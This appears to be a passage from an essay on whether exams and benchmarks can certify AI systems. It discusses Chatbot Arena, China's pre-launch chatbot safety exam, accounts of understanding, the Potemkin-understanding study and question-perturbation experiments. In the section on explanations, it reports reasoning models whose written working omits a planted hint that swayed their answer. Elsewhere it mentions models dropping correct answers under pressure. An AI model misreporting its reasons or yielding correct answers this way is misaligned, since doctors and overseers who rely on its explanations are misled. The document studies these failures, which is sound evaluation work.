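The operators of Chatbot Arena replied that any developer could submit versions for testing, that private tests help developers find out what users prefer, and that the simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* left out real differences between versions. They added that a released model keeps collecting new votes, which correct for the luck that helped to select it. This last point is a good answer to the problem of noise, provided the rating gives the new votes enough weight. A one-day examination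 has no such correction unless the examiner tests the chosen version again.

New votes do not correct for preparation aimed at the voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing shares of data from the Arena. Its win rate on a test built to resemble the Arena roughly doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score did not improve. Pleasing Arena visitors and answering academic questions are different skills, so the Arena gain can still be real, but a buyer should not read the higher rating as evidence of wider knowledge.

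### China's examination for public chatbots

China has the clearest example of an examination that an AI product must pass before launch. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a safety assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, recount that the first draft would have required companies to ensure that all training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Companies and scholars objected, and the final rules were softer.

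A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the assessment. According to the title page of the Chinese original, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), it was issued on 25 April 2025 and has applied since 1 November 2025. (SAMR is the State Administration for Market Regulation.) An English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), comes from a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard has companies build three banks of questions:

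| Question bank | Minimum size | Questions drawn for the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may bring out harmful content | 2,000 | At least 1,000 marked by people and at least 1,000 marked by software | At least 90% of replies free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should not refuse | 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

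Companies should update all three banks at least once a month. The listed risks include incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, breach of privacy and theft of trade secrets. The 90% mark is in the main text of the standard, while the sizes of the banks and the two refusal marks are in an appendix labelled "for Reference". The minimum sizes and pass marks in the 2025 standard are the same as those in an earlier technical document, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

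Two press reports muddle the refusal marks, each describing one of the two refusal banks as if it were the whole test. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) applies the 95% mark to all 2,000 questions in the first bank. A *Financial Times* report from July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, says models should reject no more than 5% of the questions put to them.

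A chatbot that refused everything would meet the 95% mark but fail the 5% one. The third bank must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company cannot block every sensitive subject, though it may still be able to block a few. Language Log notes that some companies have their chatbots reject any question about Xi Jinping. Such a chatbot could stay under the 5% limit if few of the questions in the third bank mentioned him, and the company writes that bank itself.

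### From the company's own test to the regulator's

After the in-house assessment, companies must submit their models for government review. The Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists the required materials, which include a safety report, the test questions, a list of blocked keywords, and test accounts both with and without the company's additional filters. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and tests the model, and then the national regulator reviews it again. A company that fails the provincial stage can correct its documents or adjust the model in line with the regulator's comments and resubmit, but it has to file again if it fails the national stage.

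Officials do not publish the questions they ask. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who guide companies through the process. According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the lawyers agreed that content control was central, and some said that the CAC had outsourced testing to other organisations. Testing could take several rounds, with the company retuning the model after each. One lawyer said it was not really possible to fail, because a company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again.

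Scholars disagree about whether to call this registration or licensing. Angela Zhang emphasises that many companies only have to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators made registration work like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. For public chatbots, Sheehan's description fits the lawyers' accounts better, since the CAC can keep a product off the market. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports that 346 services had completed the filing by 31 March 2025. Bit Wise found that the government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

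Foreign companies also go through the process. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) reports that the CAC registered Apple's AI service in July 2026. The Chinese version uses models from Alibaba and, according to an unnamed source, Baidu. On 30 October, Apple announced a test version of its phone software that would turn on some of the features in China.

### Agencies that prepare companies

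The examination has created a market for preparation. According to 9to5Mac, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that specialised agencies help AI companies pass, and people familiar with the matter compared these agencies to SAT tutors. In 2024, the *Financial Times* had already spoken to staff at groups that help companies through the tests.

The agencies' existence shows that companies find the process difficult enough to pay for help. It does not show that the agencies have seen the regulator's questions, or that the products they prepare behave worse with users than in the test. The agencies may not even change the models, because a filing also needs a service agreement, a privacy policy and other paperwork that a consultant could write. The SAT coaching industry, to which they have been compared, grew large even though coaching had only small effects on scores. To find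 out whether the agencies inflate results, someone would have to put new questions to products prepared with and without their help, and compare how far each group's results dropped. No such comparison appears to be public.

An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that officials had tested its model in the company's conference room. The model failed for reasons that were not very clear, so the staff asked their peers at other companies. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. The model passed the second time, after a process that took months. If a company adjusts its model until an examiner with undisclosed criteria accepts it, its preparation is aimed at the examination, whether or not it hires an agency.

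The standard itself encourages preparation by suggesting that companies build a bank of risky questions during training, use it to improve the model, and test the model again afterwards. The method for testing outputs does not require companies to keep this bank separate from the ones they use for the assessment. If the two overlap, the in-house result partly measures how well the model has learned the company's own questions, and only the regulator's testing can correct for that. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) also says it is unclear how far companies will follow the standard in the rush to release new models.

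### Compliance and competence

Passing the Chinese examination certifies that a chatbot mostly avoids prohibited content and refuses roughly what the state wants it to refuse. It certifies very little about whether the chatbot's answers are right. Only two of the 31 listed risks concern wrong or useless answers in general, and they apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical and financial information. The examination must include at least 20 questions on each of these two risks.

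A medical chatbot could therefore face a bank of 2,000 questions, only 40 of which tested whether its answers were accurate and helpful. If it failed all 40 and gave acceptable replies to the rest, its expected score would be 98%, well above the 90% mark. The standard also calls for companies to improve accuracy and reliability, but the assessor checks only whether they have technical measures in place to do so. The examination would provide almost no support for the kind of decision the FDA makes about a device that advises on chest pain.

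Preparation defeats the purpose of the examination less than it would for a test of medical knowledge. The regulator wants a certain behaviour, and a company that trains its model until it reliably shows that behaviour has done what the regulator asked. However, a model that refuses the 500 questions in a company's bank may not refuse the same requests when users disguise them.

### When preparing is learning the work

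Teachers have long argued that a good examination is worth preparing for. A learner driver who practises junctions, parking and emergency stops because the examiner will ask for them is learning to drive. Answering practice questions can also help students remember the material. Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students read short passages and then either reread them or write down what they remembered. A week later, the students who had tested themselves recalled 56% of the material, compared with 42% for those who had reread it.

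This defence holds only if inflation, (1 − w)·(g − h), is zero, which happens in two cases. If the examination draws unpredictably on the whole field, w is 1, and a candidate can prepare only by studying everything. If preparation for the tested part improves the rest equally, g equals h, and the narrow focus does no harm. For example, a student who learns how the kidneys clear a drug to answer one examination question can apply that knowledge to many drugs that the examiners left out.

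Either condition may fail for a model. An examination may cover every topic and still be predictable in form. If the patients in a medical examination always report their symptoms in full, a model trained on thousands of similar cases never needs to learn to ask about them. The second condition depends on what the model learned from its practice, which cannot be inferred from the score. A developer that wants to defend its preparation can do what Koretz did and report the result on a second test of the same subject, provided it did not use that test to train the model or choose the version. If most of the gain appears there too, the model learned something that applies beyond the first examination.

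## What understanding means and whether a test can show it

The fourth premise of the argument for deployment is that whatever produces the system's right answers would also correctly answer questions the examination didn't ask. In a person, we usually call this understanding. Philosophers disagree about what understanding means, so a certifying body has to choose a definition before it can test for understanding.

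### Three accounts of understanding

One account ties understanding to inner experience, or to grasping what words mean. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the book prescribes and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what they mean. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only manipulates symbols by rule, cannot understand a language merely by running a program. The best-known reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the book and left the room, he would be the whole system and still would not understand Chinese.

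On another account, understanding depends on the right kind of internal process. In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn the machine finds a stored conversation that matches what has been said so far and prints the next line. It would converse like a person, but every answer would be rehearsed and all the intelligence would be the programmers'. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) note in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that people who dismiss language models as matchers of word statistics in effect treat them as real-world approximations of Block's machine.

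Teachers mostly rely on an ability account, in which understanding something means being reliably able to explain it, apply it, transfer it to unfamiliar cases and correct mistakes about it. A student who understands drug interactions can explain why warfarin and certain antibiotics are dangerous together. She can choose a safe alternative for a particular patient, make a sensible guess about a newly licensed antibiotic, and notice when her earlier answer was wrong.

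### Which account a certificate needs

A certifying body needs to treat understanding as an ability, because it must judge what the candidate will do in future, and because answers can provide evidence of ability but not of inner experience. The room in Searle's story gives exactly the answers a Chinese speaker would give, so no examiner could tell the two apart. Examiners do not check for inner experience in medical students either.

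The process account is harder to dismiss, because how a system produces its answers affects which other questions it will get right. But an examiner can treat the process as evidence of ability rather than as a separate requirement. If a lookup table held a good reply to everything a patient might say, a hospital could safely use it until medical knowledge changed. The danger is that a table might hold good replies to the examination questions but not to other things patients say in the clinic.

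A student who has memorised the answers to the whole bank of questions from which the examiners draw their paper will score 100%. Unlike the man in Searle's room, she knows what every sentence means, so understanding a subject evidently takes more than knowing what the words mean. On the process account, she does not understand the subject because she only retrieves answers. She does not understand it on the ability account either, but the examiner will find that out only by asking something outside the bank.

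A model that can apply what it has learned to new problems but explains it wrongly is harder to judge. Sometimes the bad explanation means the model lacks the ability. Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes experiments on multiplication by Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues. Even when GPT-era models reached the right product, the intermediate steps could be completely wrong, and a version of GPT-3 trained on multiplication did poorly on problems it had not seen. In other cases the ability is real. Most native speakers, for example, use their language's grammar correctly but would explain it badly.

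Explanations from recent models are also unreliable accounts of what produced the answer. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but the working often leaves out something that affected the result. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined cases in which a planted hint had influenced the answer of one such model, DeepSeek-R1, and found that the working acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of them. An earlier study found a rate of 39%, probably in part because its hints were less explicit and it defined acknowledgement more narrowly.

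How much this matters depends on who relies on the explanation. A supervising doctor reads the reasons to decide whether to accept the advice, so a false reason may lead her to accept a wrong answer or overrule a right one. A certificate for supervised use therefore has to cover the explanations as well as the answers. If software only sorts appointment requests and nobody reads its reasons, the examiner can worry less about them.

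### Why no table could hold every answer

Block's machine could never be built, because the table would be too large. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, so even a table of the products of every pair would have 90,000 × 90,000, or 8.1 billion, entries, while the multiplication method that children learn at school fits on a page. Dziri's team estimated that training GPT-3 on all of these products would cost more than $12 million.

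The same reasoning applies to an examination. A stored table of answers works like a leak of the questions it contains, so the formula for leaked questions gives its expected score, with guessing in place of ability on all the others. If each patient is described by 40 findings that are either present or absent, there are about 1.1 trillion possible patients. A table of a billion patients covers less than 0.1% of them and would score about 20.1% on questions with five options, where guessing alone scores 20%. A candidate that scores 90% must be using the same stored material to answer many different questions. It has compressed the subject by capturing regularities that take up much less space than the answers would.

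But compression can be crude. If the right treatment depends on a single finding in 90% of those patients, a one-line rule scores at least 90% but gives the wrong treatment to most of the patients for whom the other 39 findings matter. Real tests also allow shortcuts like this. In one common-sense benchmark, a tree has crashed through a roof, the speaker must now "get it repaired", and the model has to work out what "it" refers to. As Ananya explains, a model may pick the roof because the word "roof" appears with "repaired" more often than "tree" does.

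The argument also assumes that the questions come from the whole range of possible ones. A real examination draws on a limited bank of questions and follows familiar patterns, and a table of a few thousand answers is easy to store. Broad success on varied new questions rules out pure lookup, but it does not show whether the candidate has learned how the drugs work or shortcuts that happen to suit the examination.

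### The keystone argument

A few questions are usually enough to show whether a person understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) explains why, and why the same questions may not work for models. It treats a concept as a rule that sorts examples. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and possible haikus. An interpretation is a function f that labels every text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and F_l is the set that language models might hold.

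1. *Human misunderstandings are few and structured.* Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, where the correct pattern is 5, 7 and 5, will get every example wrong in the same way. F_h is therefore tiny compared with all conceivable interpretations.
2. *A small set of questions can rule these misunderstandings out.* A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*. A person who gets every question in S right has understood the concept.
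3. *Models may misunderstand in other ways.* F_l may contain an interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S and differs from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.
4. *A test that is valid for people may therefore be invalid for models.*

Much of the argument depends on the first step. Twenty poems can be sorted into haikus and others in about a million ways (2 to the power of 20). If people only ever use four of these ways, at most three questions will separate the right one from the other three. If a candidate might use any of the million, the examiner has to ask about all 20 poems, because the candidate could be wrong about any poem left out.

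Formally, keystones are valid for models if F_l = F_h, but this condition is stronger than an examiner needs. The test still works if models misunderstand in ways that humans don't, as long as every such misunderstanding produces a wrong answer to at least one question in S. That is hard to ensure in practice, because nobody knows how models go wrong as well as teachers know how students do. The definition of a misunderstanding is also very strict. One wrong label anywhere in X makes f different from f*, so even a slip by someone who understands the concept perfectly well counts as a misunderstanding.

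Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of questions should score about 95% on further questions of the same kind. They doubt that the score predicts how well the model will do on other kinds of tasks, which are the tasks it would do once licensed.

### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, the keystone was a definition, on the reasoning that people who can define a haiku clearly know what one is. The 32 concepts comprised 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to judge whether examples were genuine, write examples that met extra conditions, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The table gives the share of failures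 on concepts that the model had defined correctly:

| Model | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

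In one failure, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. But when asked for a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it answered 4, which breaks the rule because 4 and 2 add up to only 6.

In further tests, the models checked their own work. Nine models, now including OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, wrote five genuine and five false examples of each concept and later judged them in a separate query. They contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, ranging from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In a broader version, a model that had correctly answered a question from the MMLU benchmark wrote five related questions, gave a right answer and a subtly wrong one to each, and then graded those answers. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time.

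Mancoridis and colleagues treat this last figure as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a disagreement means that either the answer or the grading is wrong, while an error made in both goes unnoticed. However, a badly worded question or an arithmetic slip can also cause a disagreement. The two self-checks also rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o were the most inconsistent about their own examples but came first and third of the nine at grading their own answers, so the two checks are unlikely to both be good measures of the same understanding.

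### Objections to the Potemkin study

People also recite definitions that they cannot apply, so a correct definition is not a keystone even for people. A model that can define a sonnet but not write one looks rather like a student who has crammed. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who give correct definitions would not make these mistakes, but they did not report how such people did on the same tasks. They also simulated a stricter keystone, the definition plus up to four correct judgements of examples, and found that passing it made success on ten further questions only modestly more likely. If success means getting all ten right, though, a model that is right 90% of the time would succeed in only 35% of cases.

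This objection also limits what the study implies for licensing. USMLE candidates seldom have to define a term. They read a description of a patient and decide what to do, which already requires applying knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that an examiner should not trust a model's definitions, but much weaker evidence against an exam made up of cases.

The reported rates also cause confusion. The study gives an overall "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for judging examples, but the models were wrong on only 27.5% of the questions. The study doubles the error rate because guessing on yes-or-no questions gets half of them right, so a rate of 1 corresponds to pure guessing. This correction is legitimate, and an examiner would need a similar one for the true-or-false patent questions, but 0.55 does not mean that the models misjudged most of the examples. The rates for writing and editing are not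 doubled, so readers who have halved those too have understated them. The self-check figures are doubled in the original and halved here.

Some of the tasks tested more than understanding of the concept. A model might have to build a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, and an economist could fail that by miscounting. According to the appendix of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every attempt to write a game theory example, but each made at most nine. Claude 3.5 wrote acceptable examples of every psychological bias it had defined, yet disagreed with psychologists about 31% of the time over whether posts from an internet forum showed a given bias. That disagreement may be due as much to ambiguity in the posts as to Claude's understanding of the biases.

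The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from 2026.

### Knowing and applying in newer models

The closest thing to a replication is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), co-written by one of the original researchers. It ran a larger set of self-checks on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The models averaged 0.89 at recognising their own valid examples, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did worse on other checks. For example, after GPT-5.2 rewrote multiple-choice questions to make "none of the above" correct, it chose that option about as often as chance would predict, though the sample was small.

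Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared models' self-agreement with a collection of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The models that agreed with themselves more also reproduced more of the mistakes. Ten models and one collection are modest evidence, but the result makes sense, since a model that consistently applies a wrong idea will agree with itself. A consistent misconception may even be easier for an examiner to detect because, like a human misconception, it will show up every time a question tests it.

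Several studies from 2026 find that models still apply knowledge less well than they state it. *KLEAR* (2026) gave eight models Korean questions in matched sets of three that required the same knowledge but made it progressively harder to apply. For the three Korean models, application errors rose from 37.3% of failures at the easiest level to 76.9% at the hardest. Even when the researchers supplied the necessary knowledge, accuracy at the hardest level ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Also stating how the knowledge applied raised accuracy by 2.9 to 15.3 points. People probably show a similar shift as questions get harder, but an exam of easy factual questions will still miss the failures that matter most.

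The gap seems to be smaller in stronger models. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on 400 scenarios about human rights in people's daily lives. It scored how well each model grasped a person's situation and, separately, how well it reasoned about what that situation allowed the person to do. The second score was 28% to 37% lower than the first for the four weakest models, but only 5% lower for GPT-6.1-sol. The two scores may not be equally hard to earn, so a 5% difference could mean very little. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro completed 26% of a set of Minecraft tasks unaided and 64% with hints and help discovering the rules. The study attributes the remaining 36% to problems of application, but this remainder may include failures with other causes.

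A model sometimes has the relevant knowledge but does not use it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, used short stories in which a character lacks some information, such as a shopper who picks up a sealed carton without knowing that the milk inside is sour. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, recognised the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so the model was systematically wrong. Reminding it of what the character believed raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 63.2%. A developer could put such a reminder in a product's standing instructions, in which case the examiner should test the product with the reminder included.

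In cancer care, too, models can fail to act on what they know. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of its items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. A model can mention a step without endorsing it, so these figures may overstate how often the models knew what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate partly because it committed to a step more readily, often the wrong one. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), which put models under pressure to change correct answers, Qwen3-32B's written reasoning was still correct in about half of the cases when its answer first changed. An examiner who marked only the reasoning would pass those replies even though their final answers were wrong.

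### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also study what happens inside a model, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Beckmann and Queloz use results from this field to argue that models can have something worth calling understanding. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, and distinguish three levels: connecting different descriptions of one thing (concepts), connecting things with each other (facts), and finding a principle that unifies many facts.

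Their main example of a concept comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and under indirect descriptions, or received a picture of it. The pattern was at its strongest only for that bridge. When the researchers amplified it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was itself the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the pattern helped to produce what the model wrote and did not merely accompany mentions of the bridge.

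The evidence about facts comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without seeing a board or the rules. The researchers withheld from training every game with a particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, and the model still made legal moves in those games. They also trained a second program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and the best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered the board position represented in that activity, the model's moves changed to suit the new position. This suggests that the model uses the information, which a probe alone can't show.

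Beckmann and Queloz use "grokking" to illustrate how a network can learn principles. A network first memorises its training examples and for a long time does badly on new ones. Then it suddenly begins to solve new ones, and its internal complexity usually falls. The network seems to replace a table with a rule. In the argument from compression, that change can only be inferred from scores.

An examiner still cannot tell from this whether a particular medical product understands pharmacology. Beckmann and Queloz stress that such mechanisms exist alongside memorised passages and crude shortcuts in the same model, so finding a good mechanism for one task does not show which mechanism produced the answer to a given question. A model may also have an internal concept that does not show in its behaviour. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 models to list properties of abstract concepts and found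 that their lists matched people's poorly, with too few references to inner states such as feelings. Yet two of Google's Gemma 3 models contained internal patterns for the categories that people use. An outside examiner can look for such patterns only with access to the model's internal activity, which most commercial developers do not provide.

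## What happens when the questions are changed

An examiner who cannot look inside a model can still change a question and see how the answer changes. If the fourth premise holds, the answer should adjust correctly when a relevant detail changes, such as a patient's weight, and stay the same when only an irrelevant one changes, such as the patient's name.

### One question in six versions

Suppose an examination includes this question. A boy who weighs 20 kg has a fever and needs paracetamol at 15 mg per kilogram. The syrup contains 120 mg in every 5 ml. How much should his mother give him now: no dose, 10 ml, 12.5 ml, 15 ml or 20 ml? He needs 300 mg, and the syrup contains 24 mg per ml, so the answer is 12.5 ml.

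| Version | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Original | 12.5 ml |
| The boy becomes a girl, and the wording changes | 12.5 ml |
| The options appear in a different order | 12.5 ml |
| A new sentence mentions that his sister weighs 24 kg | 12.5 ml |
| The boy himself weighs 24 kg | 15 ml |
| He had a full dose an hour ago | No dose |

A candidate who has memorised "paracetamol syrup, 12.5 ml" gets the first four versions right and the last two wrong. One who has memorised only the position of the right option fails when the options change order. A third, who uses every number in the question, answers correctly when the boy's weight changes but may go wrong when the question includes his sister's weight. An examiner therefore needs several kinds of change to detect all three.

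The boy's new weight changes the answer but not the method. Researchers often treat new numbers as an irrelevant change because someone who knows the method should do equally well with any ordinary numbers.

### School arithmetic with new numbers

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, October 2024) turned 100 problems from the GSM8K arithmetic benchmark into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models. One problem is to find the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that.

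Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range of scores on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

Chance alone can produce score differences as large as those between the 50 sets of variants, which they also found telling. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a set of 100 has a standard error of four points, and the best of 50 sets will beat the worst by about 18 points on average. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a tutorial from the machine-learning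 conference ICLR, argues that researchers should routinely apply basic statistics of this kind.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (May 2026), Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez repeated the experiment with 20 of the original models. Their analysis treated the 50 variants of each problem as related rather than independent, and only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in half of the remaining cases.

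The larger numbers may also help explain why so many models did better on the originals. All the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier, nearly every model would show a drop even if none had memorised anything. But the new analysis does not rule out a weakness in the other models, because 100 templates are too few to reveal a small one.

### Clauses that should not matter

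The largest drops in accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding an irrelevant clause to a problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. With clauses like this added, Phi-3-mini, a small model, lost more than 65% of its accuracy, and GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

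School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a candidate may assume that the clause is meant to be used. Children make the same assumption. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 young pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of the pupils worked out an age from the numbers.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *revisiting gsm symbolic do 2026 frontier models still fail* (2026), reports a rerun in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems with added clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable new ones. On all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then removed every problem in which a reasonable reader might think the clause affected the answer. On the remaining 117, the models lost zero to two points, which is within chance variation.

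The filter was itself a model, so it could have produced this result by removing exactly the clauses that confuse models. However, when a second model did the filtering, it kept 36% of the problems, three times as many as the first, and the drops were still too small to distinguish from zero. It is still unclear whether people would also have found the discarded clauses ambiguous.

### When the right option disappears

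Medicine has a simpler version of the experiment. In the 2025 study *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues), researchers took 100 questions from MedQA, the public set drawn from the USMLE, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked that this was now the right choice, which left 68 questions. The team tested six models in March and April 2025 and told all of them to reason step by step:

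| Model | Original questions | Changed questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3% to 92.7% | 48.5% to 61.8% | 26.5 to 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.7% | 38.2 |

The first two are reasoning models, and their scores fell least. DeepSeek-R1's drop is close to the smallest that a test of 68 questions can detect. If it lost six questions that it had previously answered correctly and gained none, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it lost seven and gained one, the figure would be about 7%.

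Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that reasons should score the same on both. That is true of the paracetamol question, because a candidate can calculate 12.5 ml before looking at the options. But many medical questions ask for the best of several defensible steps. In the study's printed example, the correct option was "Reassurance". With that option removed, the candidate has to decide that every remaining option is wrong, even though one of them may only have been second best.

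DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna (2014) found that undergraduates also did worse on general-knowledge questions when "none of the above" was the right answer. Bedi and colleagues didn't test any people, so we do not know how many points a good medical student would have lost on their 68 questions.

### Six changes to a software-testing examination

*Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (Ul Haq and Cabot, 2026) makes it possible to compare "none of the above" with milder changes. The researchers gave 60 models 30 sample examinations for professional software testing certificates, with a pass mark of 65%. Only the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash passed all 30. The researchers then took questions that each of these two models had answered correctly and changed them in six ways, producing 515 changed questions per model. A certified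 tester checked that the changes preserved the meaning.

| Change | Errors by GPT-5 | Errors by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 3 | 8 |
| One neutral sentence added | 4 | 7 |
| Several neutral sentences added | 5 | 8 |
| Options reordered | 4 | 5 |
| Irrelevant options added | 5 | 7 |
| All options replaced, with "none of above" correct | 12 | 8 |

Overall, GPT-5 answered 93.6% of the changed questions correctly and Gemini 91.5%. Each change affected about 86 questions, so GPT-5 lost roughly 14% of its correct answers with "none of above" and between 3% and 6% with the other changes. Gemini did no worse with "none of above" than with synonyms, which suggests that the option is harder for some models than others.

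The changes may not have caused the smaller losses. The researchers selected questions that each model had already answered correctly, so its score started at 100% and could only fall. A model that gets each of these questions right on 95% of attempts would miss about four out of 86 on a second attempt, even if the questions were unchanged. To separate this effect from fragility, the researchers would have had to repeat the unchanged questions as well and compare the losses.

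### Images and diagrams

Questions about medical images can also be changed by removing the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (September 2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues did this with 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing among the five options would have scored 20%. GPT-4o usually declined to answer without the image, as a careful doctor would, so it scored only 3.4%.

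The team then looked for what had helped GPT-5 guess. Reordering the options lowered its score by 5.7 points when it had no image, which the team saw as a sign that it relied on superficial patterns. But the same reordering raised its score by 4.6 points when it had the image, which the team attributed to chance or to less distraction from the wrong options. On 175 questions, these changes amount to ten and eight answers, so chance could account for either.

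Replacing all four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions gave much clearer results. This should make a question easier, and with the image, GPT-5's score did rise, from 66.3% to 90.9%. Without the image, it fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the level expected from guessing. Added difficulty can't explain that fall, so GPT-5 must have been getting help from the original set of options. It may have remembered the published questions. It may also have compared the options to find the right one, as students do, since examiners often write wrong options as variations on the right one.

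Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. This would be strong evidence of rehearsal if the models had kept choosing the old answers, but the scores do not show which wrong options they chose. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read.

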